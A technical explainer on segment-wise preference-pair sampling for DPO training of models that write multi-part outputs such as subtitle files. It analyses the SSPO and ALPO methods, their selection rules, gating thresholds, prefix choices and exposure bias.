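# Segment-wise sampling of preference pairs for language models that write multi-part outputs

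## Preference training and outputs made of many segments

Segment-wise sampling builds training data for language models whose output has many parts that can be scored separately. These parts, called *segments*, can be lines in a subtitle file, sections of a long document, or steps in a worked solution. For each segment, the method samples several versions from the model, scores them, and keeps a better and a worse one as a training pair before moving on to the next. The more common practice is to compare two complete outputs and record which is better.

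Two methods for translating subtitles use this idea. *Fine-grained Video Dubbing Duration Alignment with Segment Supervised Preference Optimization* (Cui, Huang, et al., 2025) introduced SSPO, which trains a translation model to produce lines that take about as long to speak as the originals. *From Utterance to Vividity* (Cui, Wang, et al., 2026) introduced Adaptive Local Preference Optimization (ALPO), which trains for expressive wording. Both adapt a general preference-training method.

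### From examples to preferences

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Engineers train a pretrained language model on prompts paired with good responses, adjusting its parameters to make those responses more probable. The result is called the *SFT model*. For SSPO, Cui and colleagues had about 26,000 prompt-response pairs in each translation direction, taken from professionally subtitled films and series, and used 97% of them for SFT.

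Training a model to imitate good examples has limits. Professional subtitles show what a good translation reads like, but their writers mostly attended to the text, not its spoken length, so a model that copies them learns little about length. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian et al., 2024) raises a second problem in the context of mathematics, which is that fine-tuning tends to make bad outputs more likely as it makes good ones more likely. A set of good examples doesn't show the model which outputs are bad.

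Preference training adds that missing half by using pairs of responses to the same prompt, one *chosen* and one *rejected*. For some years the standard way to use such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a separate reward model to the preferences and then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary and introduced DPO, a method that trains the language model directly on the pairs.

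The derivation is short. Suppose every response y to a prompt x has some hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards (the Bradley–Terry model). Suppose also that training should raise the expected reward while keeping the model close to a fixed *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The best possible model π* for that goal has a known form, and solving it for the reward gives

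$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The term Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could conceivably write, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt and it cancels. (This only works because the prompt is the same, a condition that matters again once the pairs shrink to single segments.) What remains is the DPO loss:

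$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are as follows.

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one.
- 𝒟 is the dataset of pairs, and 𝔼 the average over it.
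- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, assigns to response y.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to the same response. It never changes during training.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.

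At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ gives 0.5, an even preference between the two responses. The loss falls as the chosen response's probability relative to the reference model grows faster than the rejected response's.

The smaller β is, the further the model must move from the reference model before the loss flattens out. For σ to reach 0.9, the expression inside it must reach log 9, or about 2.2. With β = 0.5, the value in SSPO, this requires the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one to grow 81-fold over the reference model's odds. With β = 0.1, they must grow about 3.5 billion-fold.

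Rafailov and colleagues also worked out that each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. They found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

### When every segment has its own score

Everything so far applies equally to a response of one sentence and to a whole subtitle file. A subtitle translator of the kind that both SSPO and ALPO train, for example, receives 35 lines of dialogue at once and must return 35 translations.

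The model works on 35 lines at once because a line is often too short to make sense alone. In the SSPO data, a Chinese line averages about six tokens (words or pieces of words) and 1.1 seconds of speech. One English file in that data splits a sentence into two lines, "He can burn incense while working" and "to calm his nerves". The second line is a fragment, and "he" is a marshal mentioned in an earlier line. A model that saw one line at a time would be unlikely to write either of them well.

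Each line still has to be good on its own. In one example from Cui and colleagues, a character asks in Chinese whether someone remembers the Spirit King's instructions, which takes 1.52 seconds. The SFT model's English version takes 2.37 seconds, so a dubbing voice must either rush or run past the original timing. A line that is too short elsewhere in the file doesn't fix this one. The number of lines also has to match the source, because each line has its own timing and merging two lines would break the correspondence. The SSPO translator therefore repeats each source line next to its translation, and the ALPO translator numbers its lines.

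The SSPO and ALPO papers formalise this in nearly the same way. The input is x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and the output is y = (y₁, …, yₙ), with one output segment for each input segment; here n = 35. The probability of the output is the product of the probabilities of its segments:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)\,\cdot\,\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\,\pi_\theta(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

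In each factor, everything to the right of the bar, meaning the prompt plus all the segments already written, is the *prefix* of the segment on the left. This product is not special to subtitles. It holds for any text, cut at any points. The special part is the score. An ordinary preference problem has one score r(x, y) for the response, whereas here each segment has a score r(xᵢ, yᵢ) of its own. For dubbing, that score can measure how closely the two spoken durations match. For vividness it can be a mark out of 100 from a *judge model*, a separate language model that rates translations. Training then looks for the parameters that maximise the expected sum of the segment scores:

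$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i, y_i)\right]$$

In the ALPO paper, Cui and colleagues call this *local preference optimization*.

The sum is a single number for the whole response, so the goal does not rule out comparing complete translations by their totals and running ordinary DPO on the result. But that comparison discards the line-by-line judgements. Suppose translation A beats translation B on 20 lines, loses on the other 15, and has the higher total. A *whole-response pair* marks A as chosen and B as rejected, and DPO then favours all 35 of A's lines, including the 15 for which B had the better version. Lai and colleagues describe the same problem in mathematics, where most wrong answers begin correctly and go wrong somewhere in the middle, so rejecting the entire answer also rejects the sound steps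 before the mistake. A *segment pair*, a chosen and a rejected version of one segment, avoids this.

The definition simplifies the problem in two ways. First, the score r(xᵢ, yᵢ) depends only on a line and its translation, so a translation that clashes with its neighbours could still score well. (Cui and colleagues did give judge models the surrounding lines when testing them for ALPO.) Second, later segments depend on earlier ones, so choosing the best version of every line may not produce the best total. For example, a witty translation of line 3 may leave no good way to translate line 4.

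### Scoring, sampling and loss

Methods described as "step-level" or "segment-level" may score the segments of finished responses, sample several new versions of each segment (called *candidates*), or apply the loss to each segment. A method can do one of these without the others.

The SSPO and ALPO papers both include a control experiment that scores segments but builds preference pairs from whole responses. The SFT model writes several complete translations of the same 35 lines, a metric or judge model scores every line, and the translations with the highest and lowest total scores become a pair. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) uses a more elaborate scoring method on finished solutions to maths problems, which it cuts into segments. Every segment of a correct solution gets a reward of one. For an incorrect solution,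 the procedure draws 20 continuations from each prefix, finds the longest prefix from which at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and gives a reward of one to the segments up to that point. The continuations are used only for scoring, not to form segment pairs.

A second control in the two subtitle papers samples by segment but keeps the whole-response loss. It translates the file twice, keeping a high-scoring candidate for each line in the first pass and a low-scoring one in the second. Each pass continues from the candidates it keeps. The standard DPO loss then compares the complete good translation with the complete bad one.

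Training can also apply the loss to each segment without sampling new candidates at every position. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) scores each reasoning step of a solution with a process reward model and uses the scores in a step-wise loss.

Step-DPO combines all three operations, but at only one place in each answer. Lai and colleagues first collect answers that end in the wrong result. A person or GPT-4 then finds the first incorrect step in each answer, which becomes the rejected step. The original model writes several new continuations from the correct steps before the error, and the first step of a continuation that reaches the right final answer becomes the chosen step. In their example, the problem reduces to finding the remainder when −2505 is divided by 12. The faulty fourth step adds 12 · 210 and gets 30 instead of 15, while the resampled fourth step divides correctly and gets 3. The loss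 is the DPO loss with the steps in place of the responses and the shared correct steps added to the prompt.

SSPO and ALPO sample and score candidates at each line and apply the loss line by line, without using the finished response.

The names of methods and categories do not reliably indicate how preference pairs are sampled. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes a comparison method that it calls Step-DPO, citing Lai and colleagues. This version labels every step of a fixed chain with a process reward model, then pairs chains that diverge at some step. Unlike the original, it does not resample from the first error, so a result for "Step-DPO" could refer to either procedure. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise uses the category "stepwise preference optimization" for a method that contrasts entire reasoning traces.

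### From reasoning steps to subtitle lines

Step-level pairs for mathematical reasoning appeared in 2024, and several early methods used tree search. Monte Carlo tree search grows a tree of partial solutions and estimates how well the solutions that pass through each possible next step turn out. Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, paired the candidate steps with the highest and lowest estimates at each depth, updated the model with DPO, then searched again with the updated model. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, extracted a partial solution with two different next steps and preferred the step with the higher estimate, using no labels from people or GPT-4. Step-DPO, released in June 2024, did not use tree search and had a dataset of about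 10,000 pairs. By October, *TPO* (2024) was training on ranked lists of branches instead of pairs.

All of this work relied on mathematics problems having a final answer that a program can check, which subtitles lack. A reasoning step is good if it leads to the right answer, and there is one problem to solve rather than n inputs with an output for each. The formal definition above therefore fits reasoning only loosely. SSPO (2025) applied the idea to a task that fits the definition exactly, where every line has a duration measurement and there is no final answer. ALPO (2026) replaced the measurement with a judge model's evaluation, which makes the method usable for qualities that can't be timed but requires trusting the judge. Work on step-level training for reasoning has also continued. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes its spread from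 mathematics to agents that take long sequences of actions, and *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) uses step-level preference training in its first training stage.

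## Drawing a chosen and a rejected version of each segment

The simplest way to build preference pairs for subtitles is to pair the complete translation that has the best total score with the one that has the worst, as Cui and colleagues do in the whole-response control in the SSPO paper. This works with the ordinary DPO loss, but a total score gives very little information about any particular line.

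### How much a total hides

A complete translation mixes lines that happened to turn out well with lines that happened to turn out badly, and these differences mostly cancel out when the 35 scores are added. Even the best of 20 translations is therefore only a little better than the worst on a typical line.

Suppose, for illustration, that the scores of the 35 lines vary independently and that each follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. These numbers are assumed and don't come from the subtitle papers. The highest and lowest of 20 draws from a normal distribution are about 3.7 standard deviations apart on average, so if the sampler picks the best and worst of 20 versions of a single line, their scores differ by about 3.7s on average.

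Now take whole responses. The standard deviation of a sum of 35 independent scores is √35 · s, or about 5.9s, so the best and worst of 20 totals differ by about 22s. That gap has to cover 35 lines, which leaves about 0.63s for each. The ratio of the two gaps is

$$\frac{3.7\,\sqrt{35}\,s\,/\,35}{3.7\,s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{35}} \approx 0.17,$$

or about a sixth.

The chosen response beats the rejected one by an average of 0.63s per line, but this difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4s, so it is negative on roughly a third of lines. In a typical pair, the DPO loss therefore favours the worse version of about 11 of the 35 lines.

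Drawing more responses widens the gap only slowly. With 200 translations instead of 20, the gap per line grows by about half, to 0.93s. A translation in which every line was among the model's best 5% would occur about once in 3 × 10⁴⁵ draws.

Assuming independence probably makes whole-response sampling look worse than it is. A translation that starts out terse may stay terse, so the durations of its lines may be correlated. If the correlation between any two lines of a response were 0.1, the ratio would be about a third instead of a sixth, and about one line in six would be mislabeled instead of one in three. That is still a lot of wrong labels, given that the line scores were already available.

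### The best-timed and worst-timed candidates in SSPO

Segment-wise sampling picks a chosen and a rejected version of every line, so good and bad lines cannot cancel out in a total. SSPO loops through the file from the first line to the last and handles line i as follows.

1. The program assembles the prefix, which consists of the prompt, every earlier source line with its chosen translation, and source line i.
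2. The SFT model continues this prefix 20 times, which gives 20 candidate translations of the line.
3. The program removes duplicates.
4. Two translation-rating models score the remaining candidates for quality, and the program discards the bottom 20%.
5. A text-to-speech service speaks the source line and each candidate. The candidate with the smallest duration penalty becomes the chosen line, and the one with the largest penalty becomes the rejected line.
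6. The program adds the chosen line to the prefix and moves on to line i + 1.

The loop works only if the candidates differ, so Cui and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1.4. Temperature adjusts the model's probabilities for the next token, and values above 1 make unlikely wordings more common. To keep the output coherent, they also restrict the model at each step to tokens that are both among its 60 most probable and in the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 95%. Some candidates will still be poor translations, and without the quality filter in step 4, one with the right length could become the chosen line.

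The duration penalty compares the spoken length of a source line sᵢ with that of its translation tᵢ, both in seconds:

$$\mathcal{P}(s_i,t_i) = \exp\big(\max(0,\ \mathrm{Dur}(t_i)-\mathrm{Dur}(s_i))\big) + \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{Dur}(s_i)-\mathrm{Dur}(t_i)\big) - 1$$

At most one of the two differences is positive, so the formula has two cases. A translation that is d seconds too short gets a penalty of d, and one that is d seconds too long gets e^d − 1, which is always larger. The formula penalizes long lines more because they can run past the time slot of the original subtitle, while short lines only leave a pause. The difference hardly matters for small errors. At a tenth of a second, the penalty is 0.10 for a short line and 0.11 for a long one. At a full second, the penalties are 1 and 1.72.

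The paper's example is a Chinese line about history repeating itself, which takes 2.89 seconds to speak. The table shows five candidates and their penalties, calculated from the formula. The quality score is the average of the two rating models' scores.

| Duration | Compared with the source | Quality score | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.66 s | 0.23 s short | 85.6 | 0.23 | unused |
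| 2.73 s | 0.16 s short | 84.2 | 0.16 | discarded for quality |
| 2.93 s | 0.04 s long | 89.3 | 0.04 | chosen |
| 3.03 s | 0.14 s long | 91.4 | 0.15 | unused |
| 3.19 s | 0.30 s long | 89.8 | 0.35 | rejected |

The chosen line, "Even if history repeats, the past remains forever inaccessible to us," has a slightly lower quality score than the rejected line. Quality is used only to filter the candidates. Duration then determines which of the remaining ones are chosen and rejected, so the pair teaches the model about length and almost nothing about good translation. In this example the filter doesn't affect the pair, because the discarded candidate had a middling duration and wouldn't have been used anyway.

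"Chosen" only means better than the model's other attempts. The chosen lines have an average penalty of 0.220 in the sampled Chinese-to-English data and 0.654 in the Chinese-to-Spanish data, where 84% of them are still more than a tenth of a second too long. The same thing usually takes longer to say in Spanish than in Chinese, and sampling 20 attempts doesn't change that. Such a pair can still be useful because it shows the model which of two overlong lines is closer to the right length, but the sampler can't supply a well-timed line that the SFT model never writes.

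### Near the top and near the bottom in ALPO

ALPO uses much the same loop with a different selection rule. Cui and colleagues sample 15 candidates for each line and remove duplicates. They can also add a professional translation if one is available. This helps with vividness, because the SFT model tends to translate literally and may not produce a vivid version in 15 attempts. A judge model then gives every candidate a score from 0 to 100.

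The chosen line is picked at random from the three highest-scoring candidates and is added to the prefix for the next line. The rejected line is the candidate with the third-lowest score. Cui and colleagues avoid the lowest-scoring candidate because they expect it to make the comparison too easy. ALPO's sampler stores all the candidates with their scores, whereas SSPO's stores only the pair. ALPO later uses the extra candidates to vary the prefixes in training.

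The ALPO paper illustrates its scoring with the same Chinese line about history as the SSPO paper, and four of the five candidates are also the same. The candidate that SSPO rejects for being 0.30 seconds too long, "History often echoes, yet there's no way for us to turn back the clock", gets the highest vividness score of the five, 92. Which candidates the sampling loop chooses and rejects depends entirely on the score it uses.

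This example also exposes a problem with the selection rule. The five scores are 92, 88, 85, 82 and 70, so the sentence that scored 85 is both in the top three and the third-lowest. Read literally, the rule has a one-in-three chance of pairing this sentence with itself.

With four distinct candidates, the third-lowest score is the second-highest. A random pick from the top three then has three equally likely outcomes:

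- The pick is the best candidate, and the pair is correct.
- The pick is the second-best candidate, and the chosen and rejected lines are identical.
- The pick is the third-best candidate, and the pair is upside down, with the worse line marked as chosen.

From six candidates upwards, the chosen line always ranks above the rejected one, although two different sentences can still receive the same score.

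The ALPO loss happens to limit the harm from identical and reversed pairs, because it gives each line its own β, proportional to the chosen version's score minus the rejected version's score. An identical pair gets a β of zero and has no effect on training. A reversed pair, in which the chosen version scores lower, gets a negative β, which swaps the two versions' roles, so the loss favours the higher-scoring one. (This assumes that the chosen version scores higher for at least one other line in the file, because the formula divides by the largest score difference in the file.) With a fixed β, a reversed pair would train the model towards the lower-scoring version.

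The prefix has no such protection. If the random pick is the third-best of four candidates, all later lines in the file continue from that version. Anyone reusing the rule could avoid both problems by requiring at least six distinct candidates, or by drawing the chosen line only from those that outscore the rejected one.

### Skipping lines that offer no real choice

Some lines have only one sensible translation, such as Cui and colleagues' examples "Good morning" and "How are you?" Even at a high temperature, the model translates them nearly the same way each time, so the two versions in a pair would not differ meaningfully. Training on such a pair would lower the probability of a good translation in favor of a trivial variation.

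Both methods therefore have a *gate*, a rule that leaves a segment out of training when its candidates are too few or too alike. SSPO and ALPO both skip a line that has fewer than four distinct candidates. SSPO also skips a line if the penalties of the rejected and chosen versions differ by less than 0.08, and ALPO skips one if the highest and lowest scores differ by five points or less.

A line that fails the gate still needs a translation because later lines depend on it. The sampler picks one as usual and adds it to the prefix, but the loss excludes that line.

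The two similarity tests work differently. SSPO tests the pair it will actually train on. If the chosen line is perfectly timed, the rejected one must be off by at least about 0.08 seconds to pass. The test compares penalties, not durations, so it can exclude candidates that differ a lot in length. Suppose every candidate for a line is about 0.2 seconds off, some too short and some too long. Their durations vary by nearly 0.4 seconds, but none is much better timed than the others, so SSPO rightly skips the line.

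ALPO tests the full range of a line's scores but draws the pair from inside that range, so a line can pass because of one very poor candidate that is not in the pair. If six candidates score 92, 88, 87, 86, 86 and 70, the range is 22 points, far above the threshold. But the rejected candidate, third from the bottom, has 86, and the chosen one may have 87. A one-point difference out of 100 is hardly reliable when the scores come from a judge model. The line-specific β reduces such a pair's influence but doesn't remove it. Testing the selected pair, as SSPO does, would be more dependable.

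Thresholds like these don't carry over from one task to another, because a difference of 0.08 is meaningful in seconds of speech but negligible in a score out of 100. Cui and colleagues advise anyone who wants to use SSPO for another task to decide first how to score a segment and which segments to exempt from training.

### Do the extremes make good pairs?

SSPO pairs the best candidate with the worst, which gives the clearest contrast. ALPO deliberately chooses less extreme candidates. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this choice from ordinary preference training, as it studies how the selection of pairs affects DPO.

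They first built pairs the usual way, matching the whole response a reward model scored highest against the one it scored lowest. They did this for four models from the Llama and Mistral families, raising the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200. With more responses, the trained models mostly got no better on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, and some got clearly worse.

To find out why, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their rewards. They marked seven positions in this distribution: the minimum, the maximum, μ, μ ± σ, and μ ± 2σ. Seven positions give 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets and trained each of the four models separately on each dataset, which produced 84 trained models.

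Rejected answers worked best near μ − 2σ rather than at the minimum, and chosen answers worked best at the maximum or near μ + 2σ. With the chosen answer at μ + 2σ and the rejected one at μ − 2σ, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-corrected win rate of 48.18%, about three percentage points above the usual best-against-worst recipe. Pairs that were too close together did much worse. With the rejected answer at μ + σ instead, the same model reached only 34.63%.

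The training curves suggest a reason. Of the six datasets that Xiao and colleagues tracked, best-against-worst pairs produced the lowest training loss but not the best model. The model had learned to tell these pairs apart very well, but the skill didn't transfer, which looks like overfitting. For pairs of a maximum and a μ + 2σ answer, the loss hardly fell. The model learns little about the mistakes it is likely to make from a rejected answer that is obviously terrible, and it also has little to learn from when the rejected answer is almost as good as the chosen one.

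The lowest-scoring of 200 samples is much more extreme than the lowest-scoring of 20, so we can't conclude that SSPO's selection rule is wrong and ALPO's is right. The next table gives the average position of the rejected candidate under several rules, assuming normally distributed scores and no duplicate candidates.

| Rule for the rejected candidate | Average distance below the mean |
|---|---|
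| Lowest of 200 | 2.7 standard deviations |
| SSPO: worst of the 16 left after the quality filter | 1.8 standard deviations |
| Lowest of 5 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| ALPO: third-lowest of 15 | 0.9 standard deviations |

SSPO's rejected line is already close to the μ − 2σ position that worked best. With only 20 candidates, the highest and lowest scores are unlikely to be too extreme. The warning would matter if someone used the same rule with 200 candidates. For that situation, Xiao and colleagues recommend choosing the preferred answer from all the samples, but taking the rejected one as the lowest of five random samples. In their experiments, the trained models then improved as the number of samples grew, up to a point.

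ALPO's rejected line is milder than any of these. Averaged over its three possible chosen lines, the pair is about 2.3 standard deviations apart, against roughly 3.5 for SSPO. This gap is much larger than the very small margins that failed, but smaller than the evidence favors. A better argument for ALPO's milder choice is that its scores come from a judge model. The highest-scoring of 15 candidates gets its score partly from being good and partly from being overrated by the judge, and the lowest-scoring one is likewise partly underrated. Measured durations have much less of this error, so SSPO's extremes are more reliable.

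This argument relies on a comparison between rather different settings. Xiao and colleagues trained on whole answers to general instructions, whereas subtitle lines of a few words vary far less. SSPO's penalty also grows exponentially for long lines, so its worst candidates can lie further from the mean than a normal distribution would suggest.

### The cost of sampling line by line

Segment-wise sampling doesn't require generating or scoring more text than whole-response sampling. For a 35-line text, 20 complete translations and 20 candidates per line both come to 700 translated lines.

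A computer can generate 20 complete translations in parallel and score them all at the end. In the segment-wise loop, the model can't start line 2 until the program has scored the candidates for line 1 and picked one, so each file needs 35 consecutive rounds of generation and scoring. The 20 candidates for a line can still be generated in parallel, and they share a prefix that the model processes only once. Different files can also run in parallel because they don't depend on each other.

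Cui and colleagues report that sampling for SSPO took about three hours on eight A800 graphics processors. On the same machine, supervised fine-tuning took about two hours and preference training about an hour and a half. Sampling therefore took about twice as long as preference training and made up nearly half of the total time. But it happens only once, before preference training begins, and all four passes through the data use the same pairs.

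Those hours produced a fairly small dataset. Cui and colleagues trained on about 10,000 lines, which they equate to about 600 prompts. At 35 lines each, 600 prompts contain 21,000 lines, so the gate may have removed about half of them. Sampling 20 candidates for each of the 21,000 lines yields about 420,000 candidates, or about 42 for every pair used in training.

ALPO draws fewer candidates per line than SSPO but sets aside much more data for sampling, about 20% of its parallel corpus compared with 3%. ALPO's corpus has over a million lines in every translation direction. If Cui and colleagues sampled all the data they set aside, the judge model would have to score at least 2.7 million candidates per direction.

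Sampling takes even more time and computing power if the rejected lines need their own prefix. SSPO's control experiment with separate good and bad passes through each file takes twice as much of both.

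## Which beginning each segment is conditioned on

From the second line of a file onward, the prefix includes translations of earlier lines, and each of those lines has a good translation and a bad one. The two subtitle papers use three methods to build the prefix.

| Beginning | The chosen line follows | The rejected line follows | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prefixes | earlier chosen lines | earlier rejected lines | control experiments in both papers |
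| Shared chosen prefix | earlier chosen lines | the same lines | SSPO, and ALPO's sampling |
| Mixed prefix | some chosen lines, some random candidates | the same lines | ALPO's training |

### Two passes through the file

The control experiment translates each file twice, choosing good candidates in the first pass and bad ones in the second, and pairs the two complete translations. Each pass therefore has its own prefix. In the SSPO paper, Cui and colleagues keep the best-timed candidate for each line in the first pass and the worst-timed one in the second. The ALPO version picks at random from the three highest-scoring candidates in the first pass and from the three lowest-scoring in the second.

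The second pass doubles the amount of sampling, and its text can drift away from what the model would normally write. If the pass keeps an overlong version of line 1, the model may well continue in the same wordy style, which makes the candidates for line 2 worse as a group. After ten such lines, the model is continuing a text that it would almost never write by itself, and preference training makes that text even less likely. Training the model on what to avoid after such a beginning may therefore be of little use.

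### What the loss compares

Cui and colleagues have a more basic objection to separate prefixes, which they make in both papers. Because the probability of a response is the product of its segments' probabilities, the difference of logarithms inside the DPO loss splits into one term per line:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^+ \mid x,\, y_{<i}^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^+ \mid x,\, y_{<i}^+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i^- \mid x,\, y_{<i}^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i^- \mid x,\, y_{<i}^-)}\right]$$

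Here $y_{<i}^+$ is all the lines of the chosen response before line i, and $y_{<i}^-$ is the same for the rejected response. The first fraction in the brackets conditions the chosen line i on $y_{<i}^+$, and the second conditions the rejected line i on $y_{<i}^-$. These beginnings differ from line 2 on, so Cui and colleagues conclude that the comparison is not "apples-to-apples".

In an invented example of what can go wrong, one character in a Chinese drama warns another about a colleague. Line 1 literally means that he is an old fox, line 2 means to keep him away from the money, and line 3 means that it's too late because he already has the key. The first pass translates line 1 as "He's a sly old fox", the second translates it as "He has a lot of experience", and both translate line 2 the same way. A judge who reads the translation in order then scores two candidates for line 3.

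| Candidate for line 3 | After "He's a sly old fox" | After "He has a lot of experience" |
|---|---|---|
| "Too late. He's already in the henhouse." | 92 | 35 |
| "Too late. He already has the key." | 75 | 80 |

The henhouse line is witty after the fox but baffling without it, so the first pass chooses it and the second rejects it. The third term of the sum therefore compares a sentence with itself. Training makes the sentence more likely after the beginning with the fox and less likely after the one without it. Both changes are reasonable where they apply, but the fault is in line 1, and training never compares the henhouse line with the plain one after the same beginning.

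A score that doesn't take the earlier translations into account might favour the henhouse line in both passes. The plain line would then be rejected in the second pass, where it is the only one of the two that makes sense. The scoring prompt in the ALPO paper includes the neighbouring source lines but not their translations, and SSPO's duration penalty doesn't depend on the neighbouring lines at all.

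### Is the comparison unfair?

The comparison of line 3 is unfair in this example, but the comparison of the two complete responses is not. Both answer the same prompt, and DPO only uses the sum. The differences between the beginnings cancel out in that sum, which one can check by working out what each term should be for the best possible model π*, the one that maximises the total score while staying close to the reference model:

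$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x,\, y_{<i})} = r(x_i, y_i) + V(x,\, y_{\le i}) - V(x,\, y_{<i})$$

V measures how well the remaining lines are likely to score if the reference model continues from a given beginning. Precisely, V is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(remaining score/β) over those continuations. The term for a line thus contains the line's own score plus the change in V that the line causes. In the sum of one response's terms, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the total score and V(x) remain. V(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels between the two responses, just as Z(x) did in the derivation of DPO.

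So whole-response DPO has the right optimum. Given enough preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model with the total as the reward, the loss leads to the model with the best expected total, subject to staying near the reference, which is the goal Cui and colleagues set themselves. But the decomposition shows that the loss doesn't assign credit to individual lines. With β = 0.5, the sum in the first equation must reach about 4.4 for σ to reach 0.9. It can reach 4.4 either because each of the 35 lines contributes about 0.13 or because one line contributes all of it and the other 34 don't change. Only a large number of comparisons could show which lines deserve the credit. A dataset of 600 prompts supplies 600 whole-response comparisons, compared with about 10,000 segment pairs in SSPO.

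Comparing segments one at a time is unfair when each follows a different prefix. *HiPO* (2026) does something close to this for reasoning. It divides each response into a refined version of the question, some "meta-thinking" steps and a final answer, and gives each part its own DPO-like loss. The two refined questions follow the same prompt, but each final answer follows its own reasoning. Comparing the final answers therefore also picks up any difference in how likely the two lines of reasoning were to lead to a good answer, and separate losses do not cancel that difference.

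The experiments don't isolate the harm done by separate prefixes, because the controls in both subtitle papers also keep the whole-response loss. The control improved vividness considerably in the ALPO paper but barely improved timing in the SSPO paper. Neither paper tests the prefix alone, which would mean applying the line-by-line loss to lines from both passes.

### One beginning for both versions

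SSPO draws both versions of a line after the same chosen lines. DPO needs the two responses in a pair to have the same prompt, and for a segment pair, the prefix serves as the prompt. If both versions have the same prefix, any advantage or disadvantage from it applies equally to both. In the example, training would teach the model to prefer the henhouse line to the plain one after "He's a sly old fox". Step-DPO's pairs share a prefix in the same way.

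A drawback of this comparison is that each segment pair's score covers only the segment itself, so the other V in the equation, the expected score of what follows the line, drops out of training. The segment-wise loss therefore favours a witty line even if it spoils the next one. With the whole-response loss, the model could in principle learn to avoid such a line, because the total score includes both. This probably matters little for timing, since a line that runs long doesn't change how long the next one should take. It could matter more for vividness, because a joke or metaphor often continues into the next line.

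A chosen prefix also has an advantage over other shared prefixes, because the model becomes more likely to write the chosen lines as training proceeds, so these are the beginnings it will most often continue from later. Cui and colleagues make this point in the ALPO paper, appealing to a common principle of reinforcement learning that a model should train on the situations its own decisions will lead to.

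### Meeting its own mistakes

When the trained model translates a new file, though, no sampler picks the best of 20 attempts at each line. By line 35, the model is continuing from 34 lines of its own, some good and some mediocre. If it was trained only on good beginnings, it may continue poorly from a mediocre one. This mismatch between training and use is called *exposure bias*.

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) described a mismatch between how text generation models are trained and how they are used. Standard training always supplies the correct previous words, but in use the model has only its own. An early mistake can lead to contexts that were absent from training, where the model makes more mistakes. Supervised fine-tuning has the same problem today. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential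 of Token Priority* (2026) cites work on imitation learning in which this mismatch makes the bound on the model's error grow faster than linearly.

SSPO's chosen prefixes are a milder case because the SFT model wrote every line and the sampler only selected which lines to keep. But the selection is strict, which creates a gap between training and use. In Chinese-to-English translation, 44% of the chosen lines are within a tenth of a second of the source. After training, 25% of the lines from Qwen2.5-14B, the best-known of the three base models, are that close. In use, the model therefore continues from beginnings with a little over half as many well-timed lines as it saw in training. This comparison is approximate because the two figures come from different programmes.

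Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which studies answering questions in one language from evidence in another, skips fine-tuning on the task by default because of exposure bias. Instead, a teacher model guides the student on beginnings that the student has written. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites experiments in which accumulated errors did little harm to text models, but in its own tests on cleaning up recordings, performance dropped considerably when the model had to continue from its own audio tokens.

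Training on imperfect beginnings prepares a model for its own errors, but it also adds noise to the training data, which can make the model worse than if it had trained on correct beginnings. *S²LMR* (2026) trains a model to find a chain of relevant passages in a long document, one after another, and compares training on correct earlier passages with training on the noisier ones that a model predicted. The two versions performed almost equally well on documents of the length used in training, but the version trained on predicted passages deteriorated noticeably faster on longer documents.

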